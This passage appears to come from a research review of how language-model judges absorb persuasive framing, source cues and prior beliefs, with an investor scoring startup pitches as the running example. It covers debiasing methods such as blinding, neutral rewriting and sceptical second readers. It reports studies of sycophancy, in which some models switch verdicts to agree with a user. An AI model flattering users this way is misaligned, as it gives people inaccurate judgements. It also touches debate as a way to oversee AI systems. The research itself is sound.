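Chun and Elkins' main results can't distinguish these possibilities because most of their cases were not close. In the lending and triage cases where they changed the evidence, models switched to the correct decision 97% to 100% of the time. Chun and Elkins looked for hidden influence by measuring the length of the models' replies, which barely changed, but length is a poor measure of how close a decision was. Asking each model for the probability that the application meets the rules, or using cases near the boundary, would be a better test. This matters to an investor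 because a story that can't reverse a clear refusal might still change a 50% estimate.

### Claims that pass for evidence

Models may also respond more to what an advocate asserts than to how movingly they write. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasive arguments with records of whether the arguments changed people's minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A judge that weighs arguments this way would dismiss a hardship story but could still accept a founder's confident, specific account of the market.

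In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, fourteen judge models saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. They rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a plain justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate by 12.5 percentage points, almost the same as the 12.7 points for plain justifications.

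A plain justification also reduced the share of correct answers the judges rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong, which is close to pure absorption. The same model had written plausible explanations for both right and wrong answers, so having an explanation was little reason to believe an answer.

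The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text that could have accompanied any answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. They evidently checked whether the text supported the answer, but often didn't check whether the image supported the text. The effect also varied by model. When wrong answers came with explanations, open models rejected about 20 points fewer of them and four of the six commercial models rejected between 4 and 13 points fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more.

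A judge can check the facts and still be swayed by framing. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge model that could inspect a computer system. The judge confirmed that another AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but after reading a false assessment from a supposed expert, it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. This is only one example, and the misleading text was a verdict rather than a factual claim. Because the judge already had the facts, mistaking an assertion for a fact can't fully explain its error, and it also gave too much weight to someone else's conclusion.

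### Agreement with the user

Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to side with the user, called sycophancy, is a common explanation for why models are easily swayed. It doesn't obviously apply to a pitch, because the user is the investor. A sycophantic judge should lean towards the investor's opinion, and would favour the founders only if the investor seemed keen or the model mistook the pitch for the user's own view.

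The same distinction makes the result of Chun and Elkins' *The Paradox of Robustness* less paradoxical than the title suggests. They argue that training that makes models sensitive to users' feelings might also have made them give way to emotional stories. But the person telling the story was an applicant, and the model's role was to apply a lender's or hospital's rules, so it could be eager to please its user and still refuse the applicant.

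Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's decision depends on who seems to be arguing. They asked models to decide 15 legal appeals from the facts alone, using cases on which the real judges had disagreed. They then gave each model an argument for the opposite side, written by GPT-5.1, either in a new prompt or as a user's reply to the model's decision. The table shows how often six of the models switched sides, each using its reasoning mode or a higher reasoning setting.

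| Model | Argument in a new prompt | Argument as a user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% | 69% |

The Claude models switched far more often when a user seemed to disagree with them, as we would expect from sycophancy. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen switched less often in that condition, perhaps because seeing their earlier decision made them stick to it. Sycophancy is therefore a good explanation of the switching for some models in conversation, but not in general.

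A judge reading a pitch is much like a model reading the argument in a new prompt, since neither has given an earlier verdict and the user has not objected. DeepSeek and Qwen still switched in most cases after reading one side's argument, so switching doesn't require pressure from a disagreeing user. They may have taken the argument as the user's own view, but OptimismBench found that it made little difference whether a scenario was about the user or somebody else. In a hard case, switching is not always a mistake, because the argument may raise a good point that the model had missed. But a careful judge would take into account that the other side could have produced an argument too.

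Whether an argument addresses the model directly may still matter. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model was harder to persuade as a third-person observer. The size of the change depended on the persuasion strategy.

### What the judge already believes

A model's existing beliefs can decide which of two advocates it favours. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims and had 15 models rate their persuasiveness from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence offers any evidence. For 12 of the models under one prompt, the average gap between the ratings of a harmful claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 points.

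Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed did not solve the problem. Zahraei and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind high scores for bare assertions and found that the model had acknowledged the lack of evidence in 88% of cases. Pradhan and Goley's models likewise recognised an impossible confidence interval when they reviewed it on its own, but often relied on it when making an estimate.

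One objection is that true claims should persuade an informed reader more than false ones. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and further trained one version of the small model OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 criticising him. The first version then rated bare statements in his favour about 1.2 points higher than before, and stronger arguments against him about 1 point lower. The second rated bare criticisms 1.3 points higher and bare praise 1.7 points lower. The project's summary emphasises individual examples with larger swings of 5 or 6 points, such as "Soriel Anvik is smart", which rose from 1 to 6.

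The experiment shows that a belief acquired in training can change ratings. It doesn't show that the belief was unreasonable, because a reader who had seen nothing but a thousand documents praising Anvik would have grounds to think well of him. The models' clear error was letting the belief affect a score for rhetoric. The training was unusually intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones, so ordinary exposure to a company's publicity might have a much smaller effect.

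Training on preferences seems to strengthen the habit. Zahraei and colleagues tested Tulu 3 after each stage of training. For claims involving misinformation, the gap was 2.4 points after training on example answers, 3.3 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 3.1 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They attribute this to the content of the training data rather than the training method. Comparing successive stages of one model can't separate the two effects, because the data and the method changed together.

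A judge's prior beliefs about an industry can't by themselves explain why two wordings of the same pitch get different scores. Those beliefs are the same for both versions, so a bias towards clean energy, for example, would raise both scores and count as built-in tilt. Beliefs would change absorption only if enthusiastic wording had a larger effect on scores in industries the judge already favoured. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared opposing claims, not different wordings of one claim.

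Strong beliefs can also make a judge resist a text. In another test, models often rejected a false claim even when given an authoritative document supporting it. The measured effect of prior belief was 90% for Gemma 2 9B and 39% for GPT-4o Mini. A model probably has no such belief about an unknown start-up, so it would depend more on what the founders write. This could be one reason why fabricated or one-sided material so easily moves forecasts about obscure events, although none of these experiments compared familiar and unfamiliar firms.

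### Looking inside the model

In the experiments so far, researchers infer causes from models' answers. Chun and Elkins also read the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. In every emotional case they examined, the reasoning mentioned the emotional story and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant, so the model had not overlooked it. But written reasoning doesn't always show what produced a decision, so researchers also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text.

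*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect information about framing in these activations, even for kinds of framing that were not in their training data. Because a model may not use all the information in its activations, the researchers also tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. Moderate steering changed how several models responded, especially Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but stronger steering partly reversed the effect in some. The models were giving mental health support rather than estimating probabilities or scoring proposals, so the same patterns may not operate in a judge.

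Another technique, activation patching, can help locate the cause of a difference between two answers. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses it to study how models process positive and negative language. The researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, then repeat one run while replacing the activations at a single layer with those from the other. If the answer changes to match the other run, that layer carries information that matters for the difference.

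A similar experiment could run the judge on the pitch that raised its estimate from 55% to 70%, replace its activations with those from the neutral version one layer at a time, and record where the estimate falls back towards 55%. The two versions would need to match closely in length and structure so that each inserted activation corresponded to the right words. Patching the founders' claims separately from the words that describe the user and the task would help distinguish a judge that takes assertions as facts from one that shifts its estimate to agree with somebody.

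## Do warnings, blinding and neutral rewriting remove the effect?

An investor who uses a commercial model can change its instructions and the document it reads, but not its activations. The easiest change is to add a warning, and the experiments above tested several. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism corrected only part of its Skew. Telling a grader to ignore persuasion helped slightly against some appeals, and pointing out a YouTube channel's incentives helped only a little. Making models look for spin before they scored an abstract worked better, cutting the gap between the scores of spun and neutral versions by two-thirds.

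The clearest improvement came from giving the model a specific task, though the comparison is rough because the results are not on a common scale and the spin prompt also advised scepticism. A general caution doesn't identify which sentence to distrust or by how much, so the easiest way for a judge to comply is to lower every score. A judge that has to decide whether an abstract contains spin must compare the conclusion with the main result, and it can then use that comparison when it chooses a score.

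An accurate warning may not help if it gives the model no instructions to follow. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found that telling older models that the order and labels of the options were random did not reduce their bias towards particular positions or labels.

### Instructions to ignore what the model has read

To ignore a founder's enthusiasm, a judge has to work out how it would have answered without reading it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can do this with information that is easy to remove. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 a version of each case that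 mentioned neither, which showed how each model answered without that information.

The table gives the average distance, in logits, between the informed and the blinded answers. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes".

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
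| Answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the blinded ones, which they gave without seeing the information, even though the instructions reduced some of the differences between groups. No significant difference between groups remained when the conversation included a redacted version.

Logits can make these failures look worse than they are. A shift of 1.34 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, but a 99% chance to only 99.7%, so many of the shifts would not have changed a decision. Instructions to ignore race and gender also made both models more likely to answer yes in general, which accounts for some of the extra distance.

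Both models are old, but newer ones also have trouble setting information aside. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models how an everyday situation had turned out, then asked them to disregard the outcome and predict it from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they had before learning it. They may have overcorrected, though Jhang says the wording of the question or the models' familiarity with the public test items could also explain the result.

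Withholding the information worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had produced after seeing only the redacted case. The models mostly adopted that answer, which brought them closer to their blinded judgements than they had been with no instruction.

The same approach helped with disputes. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 of them, always showed the model both parties' accounts in full, and changed only which account the user called "my side". Calling an account the user's own moved GPT-4.1's preference towards it by 9.3 logits on average. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected, leaving it biased against the user by 5.9 logits. When GPT-4.1 could see a blinded copy's verdict, it followed verdicts that favoured the user 83% of the time and those that didn't 76% of the time. An investor would therefore do better to use the blinded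 verdict directly than to let an informed model revise it.

### Hiding the source

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how much naming a source changes a judgement. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, including "a person", "a person from China" and particular language models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

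When no source was given, the models agreed closely, with average agreement above 90% for every combination of a model that wrote the statements and a model that rated them. Attributing a statement vaguely to "an LLM" changed the average rating by less than one point for each of the four models.

Nationality had a much larger effect. DeepSeek's average agreement fell by 6.2 points when the statements were attributed to a person from China. On politics and international relations, it fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2, 2.6 for o3-mini, and a statistically insignificant 4.5 for Mistral. One statement supporting Taiwan's independence scored 85% when attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China".

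Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged each statement by whether it matched the views they expected from someone of that nationality. DeepSeek's explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. This is the opposite of sensible discounting. People have less obvious motive to depart from their government's position, so a rational reader should give such a statement at least as much weight as one that agrees with it.

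The close agreement without sources is weaker evidence that blinded judgements are good, because the four models wrote the statements themselves and mostly took moderate positions that other models would also accept. Agreement fell on more divisive statements even without a source. For example, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan was 56%.

### Blinding also hides the motive

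An investor might reasonably hide a founder's name, nationality, gender and university from the judge, because these could prejudice it. But hiding everything about the founder also hides that the founder wants the money, which the judge needs to know to discount the pitch.

The earlier example of the ten checks shows how much less accurate this can make a judge's estimates. Given three positive results, the estimate should be 23% if founders picked them, but 57% if an auditor reported three checks at random. A judge that assigns equal probability to the two authors should estimate 27% in both cases, which is slightly too high for the founders and 30 points too low for the auditor.

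Even this assumes that the judge allows for selective reporting. A trusting judge would answer 57% whether or not it knew the author, because hiding the author does not correct selective reporting.

The conflict complicates a common test for bias. A press release on idw, a German science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study recommends asking the same question with and without the source and treating a changed answer as a warning sign. That makes sense for a statement about lockdowns. But with a pitch, the answer may change because the judge has rightly discounted for the founders' motive, and a judge that ignored that motive completely would pass the test.

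A possible compromise is to hide the author's identity but describe their role with a label such as "The company seeking investment wrote this and chose which results to include." The judge would then have a reason to discount the text without learning details such as where the founder went to university. No published experiment appears to have tested such a label on pitches.

Blinding is also hard to do thoroughly. GPT-4.1, after being told to ignore race and gender, wrote redacted cases for a blinded copy of itself. It never stated race or gender explicitly, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of the cases. A pitch is full of phrases such as "our customers", so hiding that the company wrote it would require rewriting the whole text.

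### Passing on only measurements and methods

Rewriting can also remove the advocate's framing. One model extracts the measurements and methods from the pitch, and a second model judges the resulting record without seeing the pitch. The table shows how this might work for three invented claims.

| Claim in the pitch | Record passed to the judge |
|---|---|
| "An extraordinary 80% of our 50 pilot customers renewed." | 40 of 50 pilot customers renewed. Length of pilot: not stated. Share of revenue from the 10 who left: not stated. |
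| "Independent testing proves that our device is safe." | The company reports a favourable safety test. Tester, method and number of tests: not stated. |
| "We may reach profitability in 18 months." | The founders forecast possible profitability in 18 months. Assumptions: not stated. |

The record drops "extraordinary" and "proves" but keeps "possible", because a hedge is part of the founders' claim. It also marks missing information, but only where its designer thought to ask for it. If the designer didn't ask for the share of revenue, the record wouldn't show that it was missing.

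The main risk of neutral rewriting is that the first model's rewrite keeps the slant. In the spin study, treatments scored higher when models had written the plain-language summaries from spun abstracts. Yun and colleagues found the same pattern in their second, larger set of abstracts, with a difference of 0.80 to 1.70 points depending on which model rated the summaries. However, they had asked for simple language, not neutral language, and a stricter instruction to be neutral might have worked better.

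A rewriter can also add its own slant. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models changed the sentiment of the source material in 26.42% of cases. In the same study, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

An investor can check for both problems by running enthusiastic pitches and neutral versions of them through the first model. If the two versions of a pitch produce different records, the extraction has let some of the framing through. If they produce the same record, the difference in tone can't affect the second model, which receives only the record.

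Separating the reader from the judge can keep useful information from the judge. Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness kept an adviser's words away from the final decision, which eliminated most of the gain from helpful advice. An extractor that keeps only measurements would likewise discard a founder's good explanation of why customers left.

### Scoring how far a claim exceeds its evidence

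Another approach keeps the author's claims but marks the overstated ones. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for machine-learning papers. One model searches the body of a paper for evidence about a claim in the abstract or introduction. A second model compares the claim with that evidence, scores it from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), and gives a short justification.

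To train the system, James and colleagues collected 10,641 claims from 872 conference papers. Eight models scored the claims, first using only the paper and then with each of its peer reviews. Reading a review made the scores slightly harsher, by 0.028 on average. Two human evaluators also rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the models' scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

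The best trained model has eight billion parameters. Training reduced its average error from 0.237 to 0.153 and raised its correlation with the reference scores from 0.43 to 0.65. The reference scores are averages of other models' scores, so these figures mainly measure how well one model imitates a panel of models. If the whole panel overrates confident prose, the trained model will learn to overrate it too.

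In a demonstration, James and colleagues reworded one paper's claim while keeping the evidence fixed. The claim that the authors "formally prove" an effect scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental and contained no proof. A more cautious version, which said what their observations "suggest", scored 0.1. The system's average error is about 0.15, so it can distinguish these two versions, but a difference between 0.1 and 0.2 means little.

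RIGOURATE compares a claim only with evidence in the same paper, so it can't detect evidence that was left out. If founders write "three of our checks were positive" when the other seven failed, they have not overstated anything, and their claim should score close to 0. Pitches also rarely have a detailed results section to check the summary against. System cards often do, so this kind of tool is more promising for them, though James and colleagues tested only research papers.

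### Asking the question in more than one way

The wording of the investor's own question can also affect the answer. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judge models by asking them both a question and its negation, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The tasks also covered factual accuracy, grammar, and whether a reply gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. A judge contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both questions.

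GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in just under 6% of cases, averaged over the four tasks, and GPT-4o did so in 7.6%. Small models did far worse, and Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself in 66% of cases. Random answers would produce contradictions half of the time, so a rate above 50% means that a model tends to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Averages can hide a serious weakness in one task. Qwen2.5 14B contradicted itself in 4% of the grammar cases but 71% of the toxicity cases.

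Hwang and colleagues don't report how often the judges changed their answers when asked the same question again. They set the models to give their most likely answer where they could, but not every model allowed this, so part of the 6% may be random variation.

Paired questions are an easy way to find verdicts that a person should review. Combining a judge's answers about success and failure can also correct for the wording of the question, but not for optimism absorbed from the context. Suppose a pitch raises a judge's estimate of success from 55% to 70%, and the judge puts the chance of failure at 30%. The two answers are consistent, but both are 15 points too optimistic.

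Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, go further and have the model use the opposite wording to correct itself. In four calls, the model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. They tested the method on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about social stereotypes. For example, the model might be asked which of two people is more rational, or which is more emotional, without enough information to tell.

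On BBQ, one of the three tests, DeFrame reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average. The improvements were smaller elsewhere; on a test of harmful replies, the difference for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. In some categories, asking the model to revise its answer achieved much of the improvement. For BBQ questions about disability, revision alone reduced Llama's difference from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2.

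The correct answer to every BBQ question that Lim and colleagues used was "unknown", so a method that made models answer "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. An investor needs a judge that stays consistent and still responds to evidence, and this test can't measure whether a judge does both.

When a pitch includes a simple percentage, a rewriter can state it both ways ("80% renewed, 20% left"). This remedy worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on advice.

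### Asking for several estimates

Jhang's study found no consistent benefit from asking a model for several estimates instead of one, although people's guesses sometimes improve when they average several. He registered 45 tests in advance, not all of which compared answer formats, covering five configurations of models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Eleven tests confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum he had set as important, and it was harmful. After gpt-oss-120b read that an event had happened, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one answer lowered its probability for that event by about 10 points. The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

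A later experiment tested four other models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, on problems with exact answers. Some required Bayes' rule. In others, the models had to calculate the overall chance of success from the success rates of two groups, or from the equivalent failure rates. The table shows the average results in percentage points.

| | One direct answer | Worked arithmetic | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
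|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Bayesian problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on group problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wordings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates nearly eliminated the framing gap but made the Bayesian answers worse. An investor who measured only the gap would have adopted this format without noticing the loss of accuracy. Asking for weights made the answers even less accurate. Whether Jhang used those weights when averaging the estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves.

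Worked arithmetic did best because every problem contained the numbers needed to solve it. But a specific task can do more harm than a vague warning if it leads the model to make the wrong calculation. In a smaller experiment, where models answered on unusual scales such as 0 to 13, Jhang asked them to state a starting estimate, an adjustment for the evidence and a final answer. The group problems required only a weighted average, and on these the added steps increased GPT-4o-mini's framing gap from 13 to 33 points but reduced Nemotron 3.5's from 22 to 11.

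### Why averaging can't repair one-sided facts

Suppose an investor has a pitch rewritten in several styles and averages the judge's estimates. Each estimate can be broken down as

estimate = warranted estimate + error from missing facts + error from wording

Averaging over optimistic and pessimistic versions can cancel out the error from wording, because that error differs between versions. It doesn't reduce the error from missing facts, because every version leaves out the same facts.

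In the example of the ten checks, the founders' three chosen results justify an estimate of 23%. A trusting judge might answer 62% after an enthusiastic version, 57% after a plain one and 52% after a gloomy one. The average is 57%, which is 34 points too high. Fifty more versions would make the average steadier but no closer to 23%, and the investor might mistake that steadiness for accuracy.

The estimate can improve only if the judge learns something about the missing results or how the founders chose what to report. An investor could ask for all ten results, or tell the judge that the founders picked three of the ten and have it work through the arithmetic. Jhang's results suggest that models can do such calculations well when they have all the numbers. But the judge would also need to know how often good and bad firms pass each check, and a pitch is unlikely to include those rates.

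## Does a sceptical second reader or an opposing advocate correct the judgement?

An investor who can't get the facts missing from a pitch could still ask someone to look for reasons to doubt the facts it includes. Tang and Carson tested this idea on real investments with DealsFlow, a pitch-reading system they built with a UK early-stage fund. Its language model rates the pitch in six categories, and ordinary code combines and limits those ratings to set the final score.

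### How DealsFlow scores a pitch

DealsFlow first collects the firm's record from Companies House, the UK company register, and runs up to ten web searches about its founders, customers, rivals and market. GPT-6 Luna reads the pitch together with this evidence and rates each category from 0 to 100. The total is a weighted average:

S = (1.0 · vision + 1.5 · market + 1.5 · financials + 2.0 · founders + 1.5 · traction + 1.5 · differentiation) / 9

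Traction means signs of real demand, such as revenue or signed customers. Differentiation is whatever sets the firm apart from its rivals.

If neither a web source nor the register supports one of the four factual categories (market, financials, traction and differentiation), that category's score is capped at 78 for an early-stage firm, 70 for a firm whose stage is unknown, and 60 for a growth-stage firm. The cap is lower for more mature firms because they should have left more public evidence.

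A second call to the same model then acts as a sceptic. It receives the scores and the evidence for them, with an instruction to lower a score only where it can name a specific contradiction or implausibility. The code ignores any increase and limits each reduction to 20 points:

new score = max(old score − 20, min(old score, sceptic's score))

The table follows an invented early-stage pitch through these steps.

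| Category | First score | Outside support? | After the cap | Sceptic's score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 80 | Not required | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Market | 85 | Yes | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| Financials | 70 | No | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Founders | 75 | Not required | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| Traction | 90 | No | 78 | 50 | 58 |
| Differentiation | 80 | No | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| **Total** | **79.7** | | **77.4** | | **72.4** |

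Suppose the sceptic finds that the "signed customers" in the pitch are on free trials. It proposes a traction score of 50, but the 20-point limit keeps the score from falling below 58. Its higher score for the founders has no effect.

The cap is lenient because it still lets an early-stage firm count as clearly strong in all four factual categories on its founders' word alone. The scoring instructions describe any score of 75 or more as exceptional or clearly strong. The model also judges whether outside evidence supports a category, and a wrong judgement can remove the cap. Reviewers checked 48 categories that the model had labelled as supported and could not confirm six of them from the cited sources.

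### What the sceptic changed

Tang and Carson ran DealsFlow on the original pitches of firms the fund had already invested in. They focused on 142 investments that were at least three years old, because failures take time to appear. The fund had written off 43 of these, and 22 were worth more than twice what it had paid.

The table compares four versions of the system. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the investments by score matches their order by return, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

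| Version | Rank correlation with returns | Mean score, write-offs | Mean score, investments worth over twice their cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.38 | 67.5 | 79.8 | 12.3 |
| With the cap | 0.38 | 66.9 | 78.4 | 11.5 |
| With the sceptic | 0.44 | 63.3 | 78.6 | 15.3 |
| With both | 0.45 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 14.5 |

The full system ranked the investments slightly better than the model alone, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.105). The probability that a randomly chosen write-off scored lower than a randomly chosen other investment rose only from 0.68 to 0.71. For comparison, a simple statistical model that used only the firm's sector, its stage and the size of the fund's first cheque had a rank correlation of 0.27.

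The sceptic accounted for most of the effect. The cap on its own barely changed the ranking, and it lowered the scores of the best investments more (by 1.4 points) than those of the write-offs (by 0.6), probably because the best investments had more scores high enough to cut.

Adding the sceptic to the cap helped because it lowered the write-offs' scores by 4.2 points on average and the best investments' scores by only 1.2. Write-offs scored 4.8 points lower with the full system than with the model alone, but that drop is not in itself an improvement, because subtracting 4.8 points from every investment would have left the ranking unchanged.

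The sceptic also lowered the scores of 135 of the 142 investments, even though its instructions required a specific contradiction or implausibility. A model told to look for flaws will apparently find some in almost any pitch. An investor therefore learns very little from an objection alone, and more from how far the sceptic lowered the score.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Tang and Carson point out that they did not compare the sceptic with an ordinary second reader who could also raise scores. Any second call might have helped, because combining two noisy scores reduces the noise. Averaging two independent scores multiplies their correlation with returns by

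√(2 / (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between the two scores. For averaging alone to raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.44, r would have to be about 0.5, which would mean that the model's scores varied a lot from one run to the next. If r were 0.9, averaging would raise the correlation only to 0.39. Tang and Carson did not measure this variation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to scepticism.

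Hindsight is a more serious problem. DealsFlow's web searches had no date limit, so the model could read pages published after the fund had invested. Outside evidence supported 64% of the factual categories for the best investments and 38% for the write-offs. Successful firms may have had more evidence from the start, or may have attracted press coverage later. GPT-6 Luna's training data also extends to May 2026, and most of the outcomes were known by then.

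Hindsight could have helped the sceptic in particular. The sceptic's task was to find contradictions, and a current register entry showing that a firm has dissolved contradicts almost any optimistic claim in the firm's old pitch.

*VCBench*, the test based on founder profiles, has a control for this problem that DealsFlow lacks. Chen and colleagues removed names, places and exact dates from the profiles, which reduced the share of a sample of successful founders that a model with web search could identify from 77% to 15%. Pitches would be harder to disguise, because the product description often reveals which firm it is.

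All 142 firms had also persuaded the fund's analysts, so the results don't show how the sceptic would treat the many more firms that the fund rejected. This matters because DealsFlow can automatically reject an application if its score is too low, although only a person can approve one. An overly harsh sceptic could turn away a good firm before anyone had read its pitch, and nobody would find out. Tang and Carson recommend that users check a sample of the automatic rejections.

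The study also didn't measure absorption, since it had no neutral versions of the pitches. The sceptic may have corrected for the founders' optimism, or it may have identified weaknesses that the first call would have missed even in a neutral version.

In a separate check on 20 new applications, the reports still contained overstated claims. Two analysts who work with the fund corrected 14 of the 20 reports. The most common type of correction, accounting for 12 of the 29 corrections, was to qualify an overstated or only partly supported claim. The analysts also found nine important issues that the reports had not mentioned. Even with these corrections, analysts spent an average of 19 minutes on each application, compared with 45 minutes by hand.

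### Arguments for and against the same firm

Instead of a reader who can only object, an investor could ask for the best case on each side. *DIALECTIC* describes a system that does this with GPT-5-mini. The model starts with four broad questions about the company, team, product and market, breaks them into smaller ones, and answers them from the firm's description, its website and web searches. It then uses these answers to write five arguments for investing and five against. In each round that follows, one call criticises an argument, another scores how convincing it is on 14 criteria, and a third rewrites it. In the best-performing version, four arguments on each side survive after two rounds. The firm's score is

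score = total for the surviving arguments in favour − total for those against + τ

and the system recommends investing if the score is above zero. An investor who wants to be more selective can lower τ.

The researchers tested the system on 259 European start-ups that five venture capital funds were watching in 2021. Unlike Tang and Carson, they limited the evidence to what was available around the time of the decision. A firm counted as a success if by September 2025 it had raised a Series A round (usually the first large investment after the seed stage) or a later one, and 25% had.

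The system ranked the 130 firms set aside for the final test no better than chance. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.24. This measure is roughly the average share of successes among the selected firms as the investor lowers the cut-off, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system matched the precision of human investors. But the funds had backed only six of the 259 firms. Two of those six succeeded, and only three of the six were in the final test. A simple prompt asking the same model for a yes or a no had about the same precision.

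On the 129 firms used to tune the system, scores for argument quality also rose with each round of rewriting, but the predictions improved for only two rounds and then got worse. With so few firms, this pattern could be chance, though a real one would not be surprising, because rewriting an argument adds no evidence about the firm.

The design has other weaknesses. Every firm ends up with the same number of arguments for and against it, so only the arguments' estimated quality can separate a weak firm from a strong one. Both sides draw on the same facts, many of which come from the firm itself, so the opposing side can't reveal what the founders left out. Finally, a firm raises its next funding round by persuading other investors, so a founder's overoptimistic pitch could help produce the "success" that the system is meant to predict.

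### One advocate or two

Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have compared one-sided and two-sided arguments more carefully. In consultancy, one advocate argues to a judge for a particular answer, and the judge can usually ask questions. In debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. In most of these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. An investor reading a pitch is like the judge in consultancy, except that the investor often can't ask questions.

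The first results depended on who was arguing and what the judge could see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the advocates could read a story that was hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. With AI advocates, they were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, partly because the AI consultants were bad at arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this kind of task. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested judges who could see all the material and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

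Much of the benefit may therefore come from the evidence debaters bring, rather than from their arguing with each other. For a pitch, this suggests an opponent who has interviewed former customers would be much more useful than one who has only read the founders' slides.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup closer to a sceptical second reader. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment.

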